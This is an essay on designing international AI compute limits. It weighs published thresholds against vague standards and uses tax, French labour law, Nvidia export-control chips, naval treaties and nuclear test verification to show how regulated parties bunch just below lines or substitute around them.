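# Publishing exact enforcement thresholds for AI: evasion below the line, and the dangers of vague standards

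## Rules, standards and a global AI enforcer

Several groups of researchers have proposed an international authority with the power to forbid dangerous AI development. The authority would have to decide exactly what to forbid and how much of that to publish in advance. It could publish a numerical limit, such as a ban on training any AI model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that computers carry out during training. Or it could forbid "unreasonably dangerous training" and decide case by case what that covers. With a numerical limit, every developer knows what is lawful, including those who want to come as close to the danger as the law allows. A vague standard is harder to plan around, but it lets the authority decide afterwards whom to punish. Legislators have long faced the same choice over taxes and pollution, and most of the theory comes from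 lawyers and economists who studied those fields.

### Before or after the act

Lawyers call the number a rule and the phrase a standard, though they have often used both words loosely. *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the legal economist Louis Kaplow, distinguishes them only by timing. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule before people act, while a court or an agency fixes the content of a standard afterwards, when it judges what they did. Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) uses the example of water pollution. Under a rule, the government lists the substances that nobody may release into the water supply. Under a standard, it forbids the release of "hazardous substances", and a court decides after a spill whether the substance was hazardous.

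Whether a law works as a rule or a standard depends less on its wording than one might expect. If everyone knows that the court will follow a recent government study of which substances are dangerous, a law that says only "hazardous" works almost exactly like one that lists those substances, and Kaplow would class it as a rule. Precedent has a similar effect, since a tribunal's ruling on a solvent turns that part of the standard into a rule. The distinction is therefore one of degree. It is also separate from how detailed the law is. Tax codes consist of rules and are very detailed, while a jury that applies "reasonable care" to a minor accident may consider only a few facts.

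A speed limit of 100 km/h is a threshold, or bright line, an especially simple kind of rule in which the police compare one measured quantity with one published number. The legislature wants to prevent dangerous driving, and it uses speed as a proxy because officers can measure it and it often goes along with danger. A motorist who drives at 110 on a dry, empty motorway at dawn breaks the law but endangers hardly anyone. Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive when it catches harmless conduct like this. They call it under-inclusive when it misses dangerous conduct, such as that of a motorist who drives at 95 in thick fog. "Drive at a speed that is safe for the conditions" would sort both drivers correctly, provided that drivers and police agree on what is safe.

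Colin Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) examines a case closer to AI, because the feared event is rare and very costly. American regulators barred anyone over sixty from flying a commercial airliner. Diver compared that rule with a ban on pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident" and with a set of tables that would disqualify pilots by combinations of age, blood pressure, eyesight, experience and other factors. He judged each on transparency (whether the words mean the same to everyone), accessibility (whether people can apply them without great effort) and congruence (whether the results match the policy's aim). The age limit is highly transparent, but it grounds many pilots who should go on flying and may leave some in the air who should not. The unreasonable-risk test looks congruent, but different officials will read it differently. The tables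 may sort pilots well, but they are a nuisance to use. Adding exceptions to the age limit does not solve the problem, because somebody then has to define "reasonably healthy". A drafter of AI limits has the same three options, with a threshold in FLOP taking the place of the age limit.

### What each costs

Kaplow's comparison of costs is the usual starting point for choosing between rules and standards. A rule costs more to write, because someone has to do the studies and settle its content in advance. Once it is written, a firm or a judge can look up the answer. A standard costs more to use, because every firm must guess what a court will say and every court must work the question out. The lawmaker pays for the writing once, but the costs of use recur with every act, so the case for a rule gets stronger as the conduct becomes more frequent. Kaplow contrasts dry-cleaning fluids, which thousands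 of small shops have to dispose of, with rarely used chemicals, for which a detailed rule might never be applied.

In an invented example, a rule costs $1,000,000 to write and $100 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs $100,000 to write and $1,000 per application. Their total costs are equal at 1,000 applications. Applied once to each of 30,000 dry cleaners, the rule costs $4 million and the standard $30.1 million. Applied to only 20 acts, the rule costs $1,002,000 and the standard $120,000.

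Frontier AI training looks much more like the 20 acts. A group of researchers who favour a pause estimate in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that training well beyond today's largest models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Few organisations can do that, and none does it often. So Kaplow's comparison favours a standard for the most dangerous training, if we count only the costs of drafting and applying the law.

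That result is weaker than it looks because the figures leave out the harm from dangerous acts. Kaplow also expects rules to produce better behaviour, since people who can find out cheaply what the law requires are more likely to follow it. Suppose that a wrongly judged training run costs the world 10 billion dollars, which is low compared with the harm that advocates of a ban fear, and that a clear rule cuts the chance of such a mistake by one in 100,000 per run. The rule then saves 100,000 dollars per run, or 2 million over twenty runs, which is more than twice the 882,000 dollars that the standard saved. When the stakes are this high, the cost of writing the law hardly matters, and the choice depends on whether a rule or a standard leads to fewer dangerous acts.

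Publishing the exact number may not lower the chance of a disastrous run. Kaplow himself makes an exception for fraud, such as tax evasion. When people are looking for a way round the law, greater detail in advance can help them find it, and uncertainty may then be an advantage. If publishing the number raised the chance of a disastrous run by one in 100,000 instead of lowering it, the same 2 million would count in favour of the standard. Whether publication slightly raises or lowers that chance is an empirical question that Kaplow's framework cannot settle.

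Two of his other points apply differently here. Against the view that standards are inherently more accurate, he argues that in practice nobody spends much on judging an ordinary case, so the standard is applied crudely. But an authority that hears three cases a year, each about a multibillion-dollar training run, could judge them carefully. He also considers who bears the cost of learning the law. A small shop gains a great deal from a plain list, while a large AI developer can pay a legal department to predict what regulators will do.

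### Three things an enforcer can leave unclear

People who argue for or against "ambiguity" in enforcement often mean different things by it. A government can be vague about where the line lies, what follows a breach, or how it detects breaches. On the road, these would be an unposted speed limit, an unposted fine and a hidden camera. A government can be vague about one of these and exact about the others. Many countries post the exact limit and fine but don't disclose where the mobile cameras will be. A state can also publish a line that it will defend without saying whether it would respond with a protest or with missiles. Deliberate vagueness about any of these is usually called strategic ambiguity.

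Uncertainty about the limit, about detection and about the penalty affects law-abiding people in different ways. A driver who does not know the speed limit has to guess, and a careful one will drive slower than necessary. A hidden camera does not burden a careful driver who knows the limit, and an unannounced penalty matters to that driver only if the police or the courts make mistakes. Evidence that unpredictable tax audits make people more honest would therefore be evidence about detection. It would not show that the tax authority should stop publishing tax rates, or that limits on AI should be vague.

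### The authority as MIRI drafts it

No global AI enforcer exists. The most detailed blueprint for one comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes superintelligence built with present methods would be likely to kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty in fifteen articles. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern by consensus. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body with a Director-General would track chips, approve training and classify research day to day.

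The draft contains four numbers, and MIRI's *Summary*, which came out later, still gives all four.

| Quantity | Published limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Post-training (further training of an existing model) | 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Any training run | 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Connected AI chips | 16 H100-equivalents | Registration and a monitored site |

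An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Sixteen of them cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. Each state would have 120 days to move all larger clusters into declared facilities and hand over a register of the chips, which it would then update at least every 90 days. The chip limit supports the training limits because someone who stays outside the register can still train a forbidden model, but only very slowly. At full speed, sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so they need roughly two years for 10^24.

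Below 10^22 FLOP a developer may do as it likes. Between 10^22 and 10^24 it must first hand over its code and data and wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who check that it uses only techniques on an approved list. This middle band is in effect a licensing system, and Kaplow observes that the difference between rules and standards may lose its importance under such a system. If officials decide before the run starts, the developer has its answer in time whether they apply a formula or their judgement. The choice between them still matters to a company deciding whether to build the data centre.

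Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do. They chose to limit FLOP because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and they call compute "an available proxy". They add that arms-control treaties commonly use numerical caps because these prevent disputes over what words mean. The ban at 10^24 FLOP is deliberately conservative. It would have covered DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and was near the state of the art in August 2025.

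The draft is less rule-like than the table suggests. Its ban on research covers, among other things, methods that "would significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", and a division of the technical body decides what that means and may revise the boundary. By Kaplow's test, this is a standard until the division has classified the work in question. The Director-General could also change the FLOP limits or the cluster size immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, and the change would stand for thirty days before it needed the Council's approval. The limit could therefore fall during a training run that takes months.

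MIRI's draft is much less precise about penalties and detection than about the limit on training. After a violation, the Council could demand more monitoring, take away chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which go as far as sabotage and military strikes. The draft sets no scale for matching responses to breaches and requires only that Protective Actions be necessary and proportionate. Detection would rely partly on known methods, such as resident inspectors and tamper-proof cameras, and partly on national intelligence services, which do not publish their methods.

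*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty in which a compute threshold determines which developers are audited. Developers above the threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause their work if they judged the risks "unacceptable". Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, a developer breaks the law simply by passing 10^24 FLOP.

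This spares many harmless models, which is its main attraction. It also requires institutes that can recognise an unacceptable risk, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the science is immature. Small changes in the wording of a test can move a model's score considerably, and the UK's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also report an argument by a researcher named Righetti that the tests are lopsided. A model that cannot answer hard biology questions is probably no help to a would-be bioterrorist, but answering them does not show that a model would help. An institute that ordered a pause would often be acting on evidence that a determined developer could dispute for months.

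MIRI's bright line avoids that dispute, but its number may be badly wrong. Among the international proposals in the review, the lowest regulatory threshold is 10^21 FLOP, while PauseAI's is 10^25, ten thousand times higher, even though the people behind these proposals broadly share the same worry. The EU's AI Act also presumes "systemic risk" at 10^25.

### How this enforcer differs from a regulator at home

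Most theory about rules and standards assumes a government with many citizens, courts and a border, and very little of that holds for the global AI enforcer.

A global AI enforcer would regulate a few powerful subjects, some of them states. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at about 5 percent. A traffic authority can rely on how drivers respond to fines on average, but averages would not be much use to an AI enforcer, because one or two decisions in Washington, Beijing or a few boardrooms would make up most of the conduct it regulates. Its subjects would also have the resources to study any legal text for gaps, and they would help to write that text, since the two leading AI powers make up the Executive Council under MIRI's draft.

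The lower limits reach smaller operators. A cluster of 16 H100-equivalents is, by MIRI's comparison, about what a well-funded university laboratory has, and there are many such laboratories. Kaplow's argument that rules suit frequent conduct applies fully to them, so even someone who prefers a standard at the frontier has reason to want an exact number for the lower limits.

The harm may also be irreversible. Ordinary law can tolerate many violations because it punishes or compensates afterwards, and a standard depends on someone being able to apply it after the act. Scher and colleagues think that a single artificial superintelligence, built anywhere, could end human life. If they are right, a verdict after the act is useful only if the fear of it deterred people beforehand, and under-inclusion is a far worse fault than over-inclusion. Many people reject the premise. When Anthropic, the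 developer of the Claude models, called for the option of a pause, others in the industry and some White House officials replied that the company was overstating the risks, according to Channels TV's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development* (2026). For someone who shares that view, banning harmless training is a much more serious drawback, and the case for a low bright line is weaker.

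No court stands above the authority. Diver opens with an American judge who barred a state liquor board from refusing any more licences until it had defined its "public interest" standard in writing. Nobody could require the same of the Executive Council in MIRI's draft. States take their complaints to the Council, which may adjudicate them and also reviews whether a Protective Action was justified. Scher and colleagues borrowed much of the draft's procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which at least encourages its members to take disputes to the International Court of Justice, but the draft's article on disputes names no court.

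The consensus rule requires all Council members to agree to every proactive decision, including each short-notice inspection of a suspected site. On a plain reading, the United States and China could each block inspections of their own data centres. Other states would then have to rely on the draft's last resort, which allows any member state with credible evidence to take Protective Actions on its own. The authority would both judge and police small countries, but it might be unable to do either to the two largest powers. A vague standard applied by such an authority carries a different risk from one applied by a supreme court.

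Finally, the authority's reach is global, at least in law. A company that dislikes its national regulator can move abroad, and that threat restrains the regulator a little. But MIRI's draft extends Protective Actions to states that never joined. A member may leave on twelve months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it remains a possible target afterwards. Since an evader can't escape the rules by moving to a laxer country, it has to find a more lenient reading of the text or hide.

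Developers may well be able to hide AI training at smaller scales. Channels TV reports that Anthropic considers AI training far easier to conceal than a missile silo. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Between that size and the registration limit of 16, the authority would depend heavily on each government to search its own territory, using sales records, mandatory reports and police powers. If a government preferred not to look, the authority would depend heavily on whistleblowers.

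## Staying just below a published line

A developer that cannot escape the law by moving abroad can still legally train the largest model the published limit allows, without hiding anything or disputing the wording. When many actors do this, unusually many end up just within the limit and very few just beyond it. Economists call this pattern bunching and have studied it mostly in tax data.

### Why a jump in cost draws actors to the line

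In *Bunching*, Kleven (2016) distinguishes two kinds of line. At a kink, the rate on each additional unit changes. An income tax of 20 percent on the first 50,000 euros and 30 percent on everything above that has a kink at 50,000. At a notch, the total amount paid or received jumps. If a family loses a 2,000-euro benefit as soon as its income passes 50,000 euros, a 100-euro raise that takes it past that line leaves it 1,900 euros worse off.

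Limits on AI training are nearly always notches. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a developer that passes 10^22 FLOP needs approval for the whole run, including the first 10^22 operations. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes requiring developers in the United States to register every run above 10^25 FLOP and barring them from starting any run above 10^27. Both proposals have a lower line that developers may cross only if they meet a requirement, and a higher line that nobody may cross.

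Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute is worth 100 to a developer, in any unit of money, and that crossing the line costs 30 in paperwork, delay and disclosure. A developer that planned a run k times the size of the line loses 100 × log10(k) by shrinking it to just below the line. Shrinking is the better choice when that loss is less than 30, which means when k is below 10^0.3, or about 2. A developer that planned a run at one and a half times the line would therefore shrink it, losing about 18 instead of 30. If the planned run were three times the line, shrinking would lose about 48, so the developer would go ahead and accept the cost of 30.

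A hundred planned runs might be spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from a tenth of the line to ten times the line. About 15 would fall between one and two times the line, and all 15 would shrink to just below it. If the authority bans everything above the line and everyone obeys, 50 runs shrink. If crossing costs 1 instead of 30, only runs planned no more than about 2 percent above the line shrink, and hardly anyone would notice. A strict limit therefore produces more bunching than a mild one, and many runs just below a ban may simply mean that developers expect the authority to enforce it.

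### France's fifty-employee line

To measure bunching, researchers count the actors at each size and fit a smooth curve to the counts well away from the line. The curve estimates what the counts near the line would have been without the law. In the example with a cost of 30, researchers would expect about two runs between 90 and 100 percent of the line but would find 17. They would expect 15 between one and two times the line but would find none.

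Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2022) note in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* that in real data, actors spread out around a kink instead of piling up exactly on it. Some also turn up just above a notch, where in theory nobody should want to be.

One of the best-known studies concerns French labour law. A firm with 50 or more workers must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and meet several other duties that do not apply to a firm with 49. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses this line to estimate what the duties cost.

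In their model, a manager of ability α who employs n workers at wage w earns αf(n) − wn with up to 49 workers, and αf(n) − τwn − F with more. The function f(n) turns workers into output, τ raises the cost of every worker, and F is a fixed cost. More able managers want larger firms. A manager who would ideally employ 52 people earns more by stopping at 49, while one who would ideally employ 200 pays the extra cost. A manager somewhere between these two would earn the same either way, and no firm should have more than 49 workers but fewer than that manager would employ above the line.

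The data came from French firms' tax returns from 1995 to 2007 and included about 200,000 manufacturing firms. Firm sizes usually follow a power law, so plotting the number of firms against their size on logarithmic scales gives a straight line. That line was the basis for comparison. In the 2000 data, the plot rises above the line from about 46 workers, drops sharply at 50 and stays low until about 59. After that, it continues with the same slope as before, but lower.

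Garicano and colleagues inferred from this shape a cost equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour, or about 13,900 euros a year for a firm with 59 workers. Firms just below the line were also more likely to stay the same size. About 12 percent of those with exactly 49 workers did so for two years running, compared with 4 percent at 47 and 2 percent at 52. The firms in the bulge were unusually productive for their size, as one would expect if they had held back from growing.

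Some of those firms may have had 50 or more workers, because the headcounts in the tax returns are reported by the employers themselves. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) recalculated each firm's size from the payroll records of its individual workers, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that declared too few workers rose from about 50 percent to about 70 percent at the 50-worker threshold. Firms with 50 workers were especially likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on.

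Firms risked little by lying about their headcount on the tax form, because a false figure there brought no tax penalty, whereas errors in the payroll records could bring heavy fines. The lie also helped them avoid having a works council, since the share of firms with one jumped from about 25 to 60 percent when the declared size passed 49.

Garicano and colleagues had thought cheating unlikely to matter much, partly because France employed 2,190 inspectors. They also got similar cost estimates from payroll data, since their estimate depends mainly on the shortage of firms at all sizes above the line. Part of their cost estimate may therefore still be right, though Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, doubt it because crossing the line seems to have had little effect on how firms performed or grew. Either way, the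 spike at 49 looks largely like false reporting.

An AI authority that relied on developers' own compute figures would face the same difficulty. It would see many runs reported just under 10^24 FLOP and could not tell whether developers had shrunk the runs or only understated their compute. To find out, it would need a second record that developers cannot easily edit, such as a data centre's electricity use or the hours each chip ran.

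### Chips designed to export limits

There is much less doubt about what happened with AI chips. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted US exports of advanced chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it reached both of two limits. The first was a processing power score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The second was the speed at which the chip could exchange data with other chips, which Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives as 600 gigabytes per second.

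Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and its links to other Nvidia chips carry 600 gigabytes per second. The newer H100 scores about 15,800, and its links carry 900 gigabytes per second. Both needed a licence. But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by slowing the links alone. Within about a month it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with links of 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, an H100 with slower links, followed in 2023.

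| Chip for China | Full version | Quantity that Nvidia reduced | Full version's value | Chinese version's value | Limit then in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | Links to other Nvidia chips (gigabytes per second) | 600 | 400 | 600 |
| H800 | H100 | Links to other Nvidia chips (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 400 | 600 |
| H20 | H100 | Processing power (trillions of operations per second × bits) | about 15,800 | 2,368 | 2,400 |
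| RTX 4090D | RTX 4090 | Processing power (trillions of operations per second × bits) | about 5,290 | about 4,710 | 4,800 |

The A800 and H800 were closer to the limit than the table shows. The limit of 600 gigabytes per second applied to all of a chip's inputs and outputs except those to memory, so the connection to the host computer also counted. That adds 64 gigabytes per second for the A800 and 128 for the H800, which brings the H800's total to 528.

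The links matter because a large training run spreads its work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Slower links leave the chips idle some of the time, though engineers can recover part of that time with better software. Otherwise, the H800 was nearly as good as an H100 for training. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, one of the models that MIRI's ban at 10^24 FLOP would have covered.

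A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the limits. The agency wanted to cover chips below the old line that were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", as Export Compliance Daily quotes it. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the new rule dropped the condition on links and added a limit on performance density, or processing power divided by chip area. The density limit was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one.

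The legal briefing *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* explains that the threshold stayed at 4,800 but now applied regardless of link speed. This change brought the A800 and the H800 under the controls. A lower tier covered data-centre chips that scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, and chips that scored at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

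Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fits under both parts of the lower tier. It scores 2,368, just over 1 percent below the 2,400 line. Its density is only about 2.9 because the chip is large, at 814 square millimetres. The rules no longer limited the links, so Nvidia restored them to their full 900 gigabytes per second.

Gaming cards had a separate threshold. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) puts it at 4,800 for chips that the maker neither designs nor markets for data centres. The RTX 4090 exceeded that threshold, while the RTX 4090D, with about a tenth of its processing cores disabled, was about 2 percent below it.

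Nvidia sold the full versions of these chips elsewhere, so anyone can see what the chips would have been without the limits. That comparison doesn't require a statistical distribution, which four products from one company couldn't provide.

The government also moved much more slowly than Nvidia, taking a year to respond to the chredesign that Nvidia had made within weeks of the first rule. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned chip makers that if they redesigned a chip around the new line to let China do AI with it, she would restrict that chip the very next day. Nvidia launched the RTX 4090D the same month. It sold the H20 in China until April 2025, when the government told it by letter that the chip needed a licence. Three months later, officials said they would grant the licences.

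If a regulator announces a new threshold too early, buyers can also stock up before it takes effect. Bureau of Industry and Security officials gave this as a reason against long notice periods. They argued that six months' warning of the 2022 rule would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chip-making equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

The limits weakened some chips much more than others. The H800 kept all of the H100's processing power for AI. The H20 lost about 85 percent of it, which severely handicaps it in training, but it still runs finished models well because its memory is faster than the H100's. The 2022 limit failed because a chip that passed it was still good enough for the work the government wanted to prevent. If the limit had ruled out such chips, it would have mattered little how close to it Nvidia's designs came.

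### Do AI models bunch too?

No published study appears to have tested whether developers keep training runs just below 10^25 FLOP, the EU's line, or 10^26, the line in President Biden's 2023 executive order. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists training compute estimates for a range of models, and they show no cluster just below 10^25. The closest model below that line is Llama-3-70B at 6.3 × 10^24, and the closest above it is GPT-4 at 2.2 × 10^25. But the list is short, and developers had trained or planned most of these models before the EU adopted its AI Act in mid-2024, so it would be surprising if the Act had affected them.

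Even a newer and longer list might not settle the question. Few developers publish their compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Garicano and colleagues found that their French data were consistent with an error of about 12 percent in measured firm size, and showed that an error of about 50 percent would make the bulge hard to see. Compute estimates for secretive AI developers can easily be that far off. Very few models are near the frontier each year, so an excess of three or four just below the threshold would prove nothing.

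Developers may have had little reason to bunch below the line in any case. The developer of a model above the EU's line must assess risks, test the model, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. *Training Compute Thresholds* argues that regulators should use such a number this way, as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. For a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a run, these duties probably cost much less than the benefits of a larger model. In the earlier example's terms, the cost of crossing is nearer to 1 than to 30.

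The executive order required only reports, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Outside estimates have since put the training compute of xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 well above 10^26 operations. The lack of evidence is therefore a poor guide to how developers would behave under a ban, where the penalty for crossing the line is as heavy as the authority can make it.

### Ten thousand tons

In all these examples the actors move down to the line, but actors can also move up to it, as the great naval powers did between the world wars. In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy capped the total tonnage of their battleships and aircraft carriers. They limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit the number of cruisers.

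Most cruisers had been much smaller. The latest American ones, the Omaha class, displaced about 7,000 tons and carried 6-inch guns. Within a few years all five navies were building what people came to call treaty cruisers, ships at or near both maximums. Britain built thirteen of its County class, two of them for Australia.

The navies already had some reasons to want large cruisers. Ships that patrol the Pacific need room for fuel, and American planners had looked at designs of about this size before the conference. The treaty gave them another reason, because each navy knew that its rivals could lawfully build up to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and a smaller ship would lose to such an opponent. Britain later built two cheaper 8-inch cruisers of about 8,300 tons and then gave up the idea.

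Some navies also exceeded the limit. Treaty tonnage was the weight of a ship with crew, ammunition and stores on board but without fuel, which other governments could not check from the quay. Italy's Zara class exceeded the limit by well over a thousand tons. When one of these ships, the Gorizia, came into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, British dockyard staff could see that it was too heavy.

In 1930 a second treaty, signed in London, limited the number of cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches. Japan then built the Mogami class with guns of exactly 6.1 inches, but designed the mountings so that 8-inch guns could replace them. It swapped the guns in 1939, after it had left the treaties.

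The harm in staying just below a line depends on how much danger there is at the line. If an engineer knows that a bridge can carry 60 tonnes and posts a limit of 20, it doesn't matter if every lorry weighs 19.9. Similarly, if no model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP can be dangerous, the authority has no reason to worry about ten developers at 99 percent of that figure, or to resent them for planning around it.

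Bunching just below a limit does harm when the authority expected most developers to stay well below it. Suppose the authority sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP because it expects most developers to train at a tenth of that and considers the few who go higher a tolerable risk. If competition drives all of them up to the limit, as it drove the navies, the authority has accepted far more risk than it meant to. And if the limit turns out to be above the level at which training becomes dangerous, every developer will be past that level at once. A limit as low as MIRI's gives some protection, but only as long as 10^24 FLOP produces no more capability than it does today.

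When developers shrink their planned training runs to stay below the limit, those runs usually become less dangerous, so the resulting bunching is a sign that the limit has removed some risk, even if not enough. But if a published limit encourages developers to train larger models than they otherwise would have, the world may be worse off than if nobody had announced a number. It is hard to predict which effect would dominate under a global limit. The largest developers would have to shrink their runs a great deal to get down to 10^24 FLOP, while many smaller ones, including university laboratories and companies in countries that are now far behind, might scale up to it.

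### An inspector who cannot measure exactly

Crowding at the line also makes cheating harder to prove. Suppose an inspector's estimates of a run's compute have a standard deviation of 20 percent of the line. A developer that stops exactly on the line will give a reading above it half the time. To keep the chance of wrongly accusing that developer to about 2 percent, the inspector must accuse only when a reading exceeds 1.4 times the line, which is two standard deviations above it. A developer that trains at 1.2 times the line then escapes 84 percent of the time, one at 1.4 times escapes half the time, and one at 1.6 times escapes 16 percent of the time.

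If all honest developers stayed at 80 percent of the line, the inspector could act on a reading of 1.2 with the same 2 percent risk. So the honest developers who crowd the line shelter the dishonest ones, and a developer that understands this can plan its breach accordingly. (An authority could demand that everyone keep a safety margin, but then the edge of the margin becomes the new line.)

A 2 percent risk may also be too high when enforcing against great powers. If six lawful runs a year stop exactly on the line, the chance of at least one false accusation is about 13 percent in a year and about 75 percent over ten years. An accusation under MIRI's draft could lead to sanctions or sabotage, so an inspector would probably wait for a reading above 1.4.

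Averaging four independent estimates reduces the error to 10 percent of the line, so the inspector can act at 1.2 times the line. But averaging doesn't remove an error that all the estimates share. For example, an outside observer may know how many chips a developer used and for how long, but still have to guess how fast they ran. If the chips could have run at anywhere from 30 to 50 percent of their maximum speed, the best guess is 40 percent, which may be wrong by a quarter in either direction. Repeating the calculation doesn't reduce that error.

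There is also no agreed standard for measuring training compute, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Most estimates include only the final pre-training run, whereas the EU also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Once the parties had agreed on a definition, inspectors living at a registered data centre, as MIRI proposes, could probably measure compute to within a few percent. For an undeclared site that only intelligence services have seen, an estimate within 20 percent would be very good.

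The United States and the Soviet Union had a dispute of this kind for more than a decade. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, they agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons. Each side had to estimate the yields of the other's tests mainly from earthquake stations thousands of kilometres away. Weapon designers also cannot predict a yield exactly, so the two governments reached an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

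From 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit in a number of tests. By its own account, a test measured at 150 kilotons could have been anywhere from 75 to 300. A more basic problem was that American scientists had learned to convert seismic magnitude into yield at their own test site in Nevada, where hot, partly molten rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. The rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is colder and carries the waves better, so the same bomb looks bigger there.

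Magnitude rises by about 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield. If the difference between the sites adds 0.3 to the magnitude and an analyst ignores it, a test of 150 kilotons looks like one of about 375. The US government corrected for this, but many seismologists thought the correction was too small. Lynn Sykes of Columbia University and others argued that the largest Soviet tests clustered at about 150 kilotons, as one would expect if the Soviet Union was testing up to the limit. In 1986 the CIA changed its method and lowered its estimates by about a fifth. Two years later Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet record was consistent with compliance.

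The published limit was unambiguous and applied to only two countries, but it still led to years of accusations, because the Soviet Union was probably testing close to it and American instruments had a bias that nobody could measure from outside the country. The two governments settled the dispute through on-site measurement. In 1988 each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, and in 1990 they added a protocol allowing on-site measurements of tests planned above 50 kilotons. The treaty entered into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed and seven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear test.

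## Reaching the same capability with less of what is counted

The 150-kiloton limit at least measured what the two governments wanted to restrain, the size of the explosion. Scher and colleagues want to prevent danger from what a model can do, but their limit is in FLOP, which measures one input to the model and is only a proxy for that danger. A developer can keep honest records, stay well below the line, and still build something more dangerous than the drafters thought possible with that much computing.

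Britain's old car tax had the same weakness. From 1921 owners paid a pound a year for each unit of horsepower, which the government calculated from the number of cylinders and their diameter. The formula ignored the stroke, which is how far the pistons travelled, so manufacturers built engines with narrow cylinders and long strokes. The Austin Seven of 1923 and the Morris Eight of 1934 were both taxed as roughly 8 horsepower, but the Austin's engine produced about 10 and the Morris's about 23.

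The Morris had a stroke about 18 percent longer, which explains only a small part of the difference. Most of it came from better fuel and engine design, which would have arrived under any tax. Lengthening the stroke because the formula ignores it is substitution. The general improvement in engines is drift, which happens even if nobody is trying to avoid the tax. An enforcer can accuse someone of substitution if the law allows it, but nobody is responsible for drift, so the government can only change the formula.

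Outsiders can't easily tell whether an AI developer that adopts a more efficient training method is avoiding the limit or just wants to spend less on electricity.

### Compute that the count leaves out

Researchers usually name three ways a developer can get more capability than a model's training count suggests. It can build on a model that someone else has already trained, train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), or let a finished model do far more computation each time someone uses it. Much of the relevant compute goes uncounted because it is used before counting starts in the first two cases and after counting stops in the third.

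MIRI's draft treaty limits further training of an existing model to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of what it allows for a new one. In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. The limit for existing models is lower because the treaty could not recall those copies.

Distillation gets less attention in the draft. Developers must show inspectors all the training data for a run above 10^22 FLOP, and the list of approved techniques covers ways of generating data. An inspector could therefore object to data that came from a stronger model. Nobody checks the training data for runs below 10^22 FLOP.

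The draft deliberately leaves the third route open. People could keep using every model that existed before the treaty, however large, on as many registered chips as they liked. Scher and colleagues argue that it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI than what an existing one is doing, and that controls on use would be more invasive. In August 2025 they also thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer through use alone. Somebody would have to reassess this for the models that exist when the treaty starts.

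How much capability a system can gain by using more compute for each answer is uncertain. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that an ability that normally takes 10^26 FLOP of training might take only 10^24 in such a system. The lower figure is also the threshold in MIRI's ban. But Ansari presents the hundredfold saving as a possibility and does not measure it for any particular model.

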